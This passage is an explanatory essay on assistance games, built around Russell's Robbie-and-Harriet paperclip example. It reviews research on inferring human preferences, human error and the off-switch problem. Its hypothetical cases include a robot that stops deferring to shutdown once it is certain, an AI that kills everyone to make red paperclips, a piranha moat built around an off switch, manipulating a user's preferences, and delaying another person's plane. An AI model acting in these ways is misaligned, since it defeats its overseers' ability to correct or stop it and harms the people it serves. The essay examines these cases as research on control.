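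Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way, with messages as the actions and a written description of the user's task as θ. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) sets up a game of this kind. Existing solvers could not handle goals expressed in ordinary language, so the paper's system approximates a solution, without further training. A language model lists several things the user might want, weighs them against the conversation and simulates answers to possible questions. The system asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. The same calculation gave Robbie's question its value of $17.78.

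On a benchmark of cooking tasks with hidden preferences, the system satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked roughly five times as many questions. The users were simulated. The system also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that becomes useful only after a second one.

### Learning a code by playing repeatedly

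These methods let the designer choose or assume the human's strategy. The 2016 paper left open how two independent players could arrive at matching strategies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell also co-wrote, addresses this question for a game repeated over *T* rounds. In each round, the human sees a value of θ, which may change between rounds, and acts. The assistant sees her action but not θ, and responds. Both then receive the same payoff.

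The paper compares the players' total payoff with what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned over the same rounds. It gives learning algorithms for both players that guarantee about 63 percent of that benchmark (exactly 1 − 1/*e*), minus a shortfall that grows roughly in proportion to *T*^(3/4), where *T* is the number of rounds. The shortfall grows more slowly than *T*, so it becomes negligible per round in a long enough game.

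The human's algorithm uses the preferences she has had so far to work out a good plan for both players, then follows her half and seldom changes the plan. The assistant's algorithm keeps a separate record for each of her possible actions and learns which response has brought the highest reward. If Robbie played this way, he would try different batches after seeing two paperclips and settle on the one with the highest reward. The two don't need to agree on anything in advance, because her signals stay stable long enough for him to learn what they mean.

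The human and the assistant learn faster if they agree on a code beforehand. The human can then announce a new plan through a sequence of actions, so the assistant doesn't have to discover it by trial and error. The shortfall grows roughly in proportion to √*T*, which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the shortfall per round falls by a factor of 100, instead of 10 without a code.

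Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share above 63 percent, unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem in the class NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof uses games in which the human's actions have no value except as signals. If she has ten signals, the assistant can have at most ten different replies, and each reply satisfies some of her possible preferences. Choosing ten replies that together satisfy as many preferences as possible is a hard problem called maximum coverage, which has the same limit, 1 − 1/*e*.

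This limit applies to the worst cases among large games and matters little for a small one. In the paperclip game, 63 percent of the best average payoff is $43.79, less than the $51.50 the players earn when Robbie ignores Harriet, so they would do better to check each of his 27 plans.

The learning result also depends on the assistant seeing the payoff after every round, which Robbie never does. In the paperclip game, a single payoff would reveal Harriet's preferences. If the two had made 92 staples and Robbie saw a payoff of $50.60, he could calculate that a staple is worth 55¢ and a paperclip 45¢. In the repeated game θ may have changed by the next round, so the assistant mainly learns from the payoff whether it read the last signal correctly. If Robbie had the code backwards and saw the payoffs, he would notice that his batches kept earning too little. For him to see them, someone would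 have to measure how much good each batch did Harriet and report it to him, whereas under Russell's third principle he has only her behaviour to learn from.

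## Objections to what the game assumes

Robbie can learn from Harriet's behaviour only if he knows roughly how she chooses, her real preferences are among those he considers possible, and those preferences are settled. Critics have challenged each of these assumptions, as well as Russell's claim that a robot built this way will let people switch it off.

### Harriet may not teach

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* gave the two roles in the equilibrium their usual names. A pedagogic human chooses her actions partly for what they tell the robot. A pragmatic robot interprets her actions on the assumption that she is doing this, while a literal robot interprets them as if she were alone, as IRL does. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* does not require the human to play perfectly. It makes her probability of choosing an action proportional to

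exp(β × the value of the action),

where β measures how reliably she picks the best one. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she makes fewer mistakes, especially expensive ones.

In a simulated kitchen with four recipes and β = 5, a pedagogic human and a pragmatic robot cooked the right dish 97 percent of the time. A literal robot and a human who ignored the robot's inferences did so 46 percent of the time. When the human was very erratic (β = 1), the success rates fell to 29 and 24 percent.

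The simulated human behaved just as the pragmatic robot expected. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when the robot's expectation is wrong. They proved that in any game with a shared payoff, the four possible pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties allowed:

1. pedagogic human, pragmatic robot
2. pedagogic human, literal robot
3. greedy human, literal robot
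4. greedy human, pragmatic robot

The proof has three steps. The pragmatic robot's strategy is the best response to a pedagogic human, so that pair does at least as well as a pedagogic human with a literal robot. The pedagogic human adapts to the literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as a greedy human would. The literal robot's strategy is the best response to a greedy human, so the pragmatic robot can do no better with her. It is therefore safer for a designer to wrongly assume that people are not teaching than to wrongly assume that they are.

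In the paperclip game the choice makes no difference, because both robots give the same replies.

Milli and Dragan also tested the ranking on data from an earlier experiment with 60 people. Each person moved around a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, crossing tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. In one condition, people were asked simply to score points. In the other, they knew that a learner would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that they would earn the learner's points as a bonus. Milli and Dragan then checked how often each type of robot could work out the rules from a route.

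As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did worst with people who were not teaching. But the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70 percent of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent and the literal robot's barely changed. This explains only part of the result, since at 90 percent the pragmatic robot would still have been ahead.

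Milli and Dragan show that one model of people can predict behaviour better than another and still be worse for inferring goals. The better predictor may be more accurate on actions that already reveal the goal but less accurate on ambiguous actions, which are the ones the robot needs help interpreting.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* defends pragmatic robots by arguing that they give the human more control, even if their model of her is inaccurate. Its evidence is the block-building game, where she cannot make a literal robot build the shape that requires a side placement if the robot initially assigns that shape a probability below 1/3.

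The paper doesn't work out how the pragmatic robot fares with someone who isn't teaching, but this follows from the rules. If the starting probability is 1/4, the pairs build the right shape this often:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human teaches | 75% | 100% |
| Human is greedy | 75% | 62.5% |

The pragmatic robot is the better choice here if more than a third of people teach. Its failures are also more forgivable, because a person can avoid them once she learns how it interprets her. The literal robot always fails a person who wants the less expected shape, however well she understands it.

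The proof assumes that signals carry no penalty and that the players are rational in the limit. When the prior strongly favours the wrong shape, the human has a reason to signal only because she expects a literal robot to deviate occasionally from its best move. The rarer she thinks these deviations are, the more exactly she has to calculate to act on them. The work involved no human participants, so Milli and Dragan's evidence about how people actually teach still stands.

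### The truth may lie outside Robbie's prior

Robbie's prior in the paperclip game covers every value from 0¢ to $1, so it includes the true value. In *Human Compatible* (pages 200–202), Russell considers a Robbie who is certain that a paperclip is worth between 25¢ and 75¢ to Harriet, when it is worth 12¢. This Robbie will never learn the true value, and with enough evidence he becomes certain of 25¢, the closest value his prior allows.

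For example, suppose someone keeps offering Harriet four paperclips for one of her staples. The four paperclips together are worth 48¢ to her and the staple is worth 88¢, so she refuses. The trade would benefit her if θ were above 20¢, and every value Robbie considers possible is above that. He can therefore only treat her refusal as a mistake, and he favors the value of θ that makes the mistake smallest. Under the noisy model above, with values in dollars and β = 2, the chance that she refuses is 38 percent if θ is 25¢, 5 percent if it is 50¢ and 0.4 percent if it is 75¢. Each refusal makes 25¢ about eight times more likely relative to 50¢. After ten refusals, the ratio has grown by a factor of about a billion.

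The error does no harm in the original game, where 90 staples is the right batch at both 12¢ and 25¢. But suppose someone offers Robbie the same trade for all 90 staples. He accepts without seeing any reason to ask Harriet first, because he expects to turn $67.50 into $90.00. By her real values, he turns $79.20 into $43.20, through the same trade she refused ten times. As Russell points out, a Robbie who is nearly certain behaves like the machines with fixed objectives that assistance games were meant to replace.

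Russell's remedy is for Robbie to give some probability to every logically possible preference. Harriet might even dislike staples enough to pay someone to remove them, so Robbie should allow negative values. This is hard to do, because a preference may not fit on Robbie's scale at all. Russell imagines a Harriet who values paperclips at 12¢ on weekdays and 80¢ at weekends. No single θ describes her. If Robbie settled on her average over the week, about 31¢, he would make 90 staples every day. On a Saturday they would be worth $18 to her, while 90 paperclips would have been worth $72.

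Designers also can't list everything people care about. In another of Russell's examples, Robbie manages the climate with a list of concerns such as sea level and rainfall. The colour of the sky isn't on the list, so he turns it orange for a slight improvement in the rest. Russell wants a robot that leaves room for an unlimited number of unknown concerns and infers a new one when those it knows can't explain Harriet's choices. In 2019 he knew of "no working examples of Robbies of this kind". AssistanceZero isn't one, because its 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses all consist of the same ten types of block.

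A more modest safeguard is for Robbie to check how well his best explanation fits Harriet's behaviour. Even if θ were 25¢, the chance of ten refusals in a row would be only about 1 in 17,000. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* notes that a robot that sees actions unlikely under all its hypotheses would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. This would have prevented the bad trade, but it wouldn't have told Robbie what Harriet wanted. The check also works only if her behaviour looks unlikely enough to trigger it.

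### Harriet makes mistakes

If Harriet makes two staples, she may like staples and have chosen well, or she may like paperclips and have chosen badly. A Harriet who always makes the item she likes less behaves exactly like a Harriet with the opposite tastes who always chooses well. If Robbie thought the two equally likely, he would learn nothing about θ, however many items Harriet made.

Spizzirri (2026) makes the point more generally in *The Specification Trap*. Someone who chooses one option over another may be acting on a deep ethical commitment, a passing whim or social pressure. She may also have misunderstood the options, or be trying to influence what the AI does later. The recorded choice is the same in every case, so Spizzirri argues that collecting more choices cannot show why she made them.

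Robbie can tolerate frequent mistakes by Harriet if he knows how often she makes them. Suppose a greedy Harriet picks the wrong item with probability *e*. When she makes two paperclips, Robbie's average for θ is 75 − 50*e* cents instead of 75¢. He still does best to make 90 paperclips as long as this average is above 55.6¢, which is true for any error rate below 39 percent. But he cannot learn *e* from her choices alone, because an error rate of 20 percent and one of 80 percent produce the same pattern if her tastes are reversed.

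Some assumption about human error therefore has to come from outside the game. The noisy model assumes that people seldom make mistakes that leave them much worse off, which is plausible enough to rule out a Harriet who is always wrong. The model handles slips better than false beliefs. In Russell's example, a tired Harriet sends Robbie for coffee because she wrongly believes that the petrol station sells it. She needs perking up and might be just as happy with tea. Robbie has to infer what she believes as well as what she wants, or he will conclude that she especially likes coffee.

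Harriet can also tell Robbie when she has made a mistake, since speech counts as behaviour under the third principle. Hearing her say "I picked up the wrong box" would help him distinguish a slip from a preference far better than seeing her pick up another box. Robbie still has to judge when people describe themselves accurately, but he can compare what she says with what she does. The objection is decisive against a robot that learns from choices alone, without assumptions about people. It is weaker against a robot with a decent theory of human psychology, though it shows how much that robot depends on its theory.

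### Deference may run out

Russell calls the off-switch problem the core of the problem of control, and his second example of an assistance game addresses it. Robbie, now a personal assistant, can book Harriet an expensive hotel, switch himself off, or explain his plan and wait for her decision. Robbie thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her. Booking at once is worth +10 on average, and switching himself off is worth 0. If he waits, she has a 40 percent chance of switching him off, for a value of 0, and a 60 percent chance of letting him continue, for an average of +30. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = +18.

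Robbie gains 8 by letting Harriet decide whether to switch him off, because she will stop him when the booking would do harm. Russell reports a general proof that Robbie prefers to let her decide unless he is certain that he is about to do what she would do herself.

The proof assumes that Harriet decides correctly. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 18 − 26*e*, and Robbie does better to book at once when *e* is above 31 percent. Russell accepts this consequence, since a self-driving car should not let a naughty two-year-old switch it off on the motorway. But Robbie can tolerate less error as he learns. If he narrows the range of possible values to between −10 and +60, waiting is worth only 0.71 more than acting, and an error rate of 2.7 percent cancels that gain. Once he is sure that the value is positive, he gains nothing by waiting even if Harriet never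 errs, and any chance of error or loss from delay makes acting alone the better choice.

Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 10/3/22* (2022) describes the problem of fully updated deference, a similar objection from Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A robot is fully updated when it has nothing more to learn from people. In the episode's illustration, programmers build an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but isn't sure what that colour is. They try to persuade it to let them switch it off, since otherwise it may never be certain of the colour. It asks them their favourite colour, and when they say red, it kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

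This AI was uncertain about colour but not about paperclips, so its prior excluded what people really wanted. Russell answers the objection by distinguishing this case from one in which Robbie's prior gives some probability to Harriet's true preferences. In that case, Robbie becomes more accurate as he becomes more certain. By the time he stops deferring, he does exactly what she would have done, and she never wants to switch him off. A robot with a great deal at stake would also be slow to reach that point, because even a small chance of correcting a terrible mistake would be worth a long delay.

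The answer is sound as far as it goes, but people want an off switch mainly for cases where the designers have made a mistake. If they get the prior or the model of Harriet wrong, Robbie can become certain of something false, as he did at 25¢, and then he has no reason to defer just when Harriet needs him to. His uncertainty gives good protection against errors he has allowed for, but very little against others.

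In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that if the human sometimes errs, a robot will stay under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants, rather than relying on a single best guess. They also propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority, so that no amount of success at a task could outweigh disobeying one. A robot with this ranking would obey even when it was certain that Harriet was wrong, but Russell's Robbie would not.

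Russell calls his general worry about rules of this sort the loophole principle. A clever robot told to fetch the coffee without disabling its off switch might leave the switch working and surround it with a moat full of piranhas. Benavoli and colleagues start from a better position by ranking the robot's preferences instead of adding a prohibition to its task. They still have to define evasion broadly enough to include the moat, and they acknowledge that a preference about shutdown is hard to learn from data when it depends on what the human has just said.

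### There may be no single θ to find

Harriet may be unable to rank some options. Suppose she judges office supplies by how neat they look and how well they hold, but has no way to weigh one against the other. A paperclip is worth 70¢ to her for neatness and 30¢ for hold. If forced to choose, she may choose differently on different days. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot which assumes a complete ranking will mistake this for irrationality. By the off-switch calculation, the robot then has less reason to defer to her.

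Their remedy is to let the robot learn several utility functions and reject an option only if another is better on every scale. In a simulation with two hidden scales, their method recovered both well enough to reproduce the person's choices, using 100 choices among 60 options. In the paperclip game, this would tell Robbie when Harriet's conflict matters. If a paperclip were worth 20¢ on one scale and 30¢ on the other, 90 staples would be the best batch on both. With 70¢ and 30¢, the three batches look like this:

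| Robbie makes | Value for neatness | Value for hold |
|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | $63 | $27 |
| 50 of each | $50 | $50 |
| 90 staples | $27 | $63 |

No batch beats another on both scales, but Robbie has to make one of them. Spizzirri regards this as the real difficulty. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he argues that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so the true utility function that an assistance game tries to estimate does not exist. A robot with several scales can represent the conflict, but when it acts it must weigh them, pick arbitrarily or ask. Spizzirri objects that asking every time becomes impractical as decisions multiply. For a batch of stationery, asking takes little effort and any of the three options is defensible. His objection has more force for a system that makes millions of decisions about other people, because an arbitrary rule applied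 that often amounts to a policy, even though nobody chose it.

Preferences also change. A θ with more numbers can represent predictable change, and Russell's example of a Harriet whose preferences differ between weekdays and weekends needs only two numbers instead of one. Change that the robot causes is harder to handle. Russell argues in the opening chapter of *Human Compatible* that social media algorithms designed to maximise clicks learn to alter their users, because people with more extreme views are easier to predict. An assistance game could create a similar incentive. If Robbie could persuade a Harriet who values paperclips at 45¢ to value them at $1, 90 paperclips would be worth $40.50 by her old preferences but $90 by her new ones, far more than anything he could make for her before.

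The standard theory fixes Harriet's preferences, θ, at the start, so it avoids the question of what Robbie should do if they change. If he counts only her original preferences, he has no reason to manipulate her, but he will also ignore her when she changes her mind for good reasons. If he counts whatever she ends up wanting, he has a reason to change her preferences. A larger model could include her preferences before and after a change, along with the ways Robbie might influence them. Someone would still have to decide which changes are legitimate, and Harriet's later behaviour can't settle this because she would be content even if Robbie had successfully manipulated her.

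When there are many Harriets, learning their different tastes is easier than deciding what to do when the robot cannot satisfy them all. Russell compares the robot to a chef who learns to cook dishes she would not order herself. A machine could in principle keep a separate model of each of the world's eight billion people, and it would not have to build each one from scratch because people have much in common. Making the robot loyal only to its owner would not resolve conflicts between people. In one of Russell's examples, Harriet has booked a meeting with the secretary-general at the same time as her anniversary dinner, and Robbie fixes this by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Russell doubts that laws could contain such a robot, since it would look for loopholes or ways to avoid detection.

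The alternative is to weigh people's preferences against each other, but one of the paperclip game's simplifications works only for a single person. Russell made Harriet's two values add up to $1 because only their ratio affects what one person should want. Suppose a second Harriet joins her, and a paperclip is worth 20¢ to the first and 80¢ to the second, with staples the reverse. Adding their payoffs, 90 of either item are worth $90 and 50 of each are worth $100, so Robbie should split the batch. But if the second Harriet cares ten times as much about stationery, her values should be $8 for a paperclip and $2 for a staple. Ninety paperclips are then worth $738 to them together, and 50 of each only $550. Each Harriet would make the same choices on her own in either case, so Robbie could not learn which sum is right by watching them, however long he watched.
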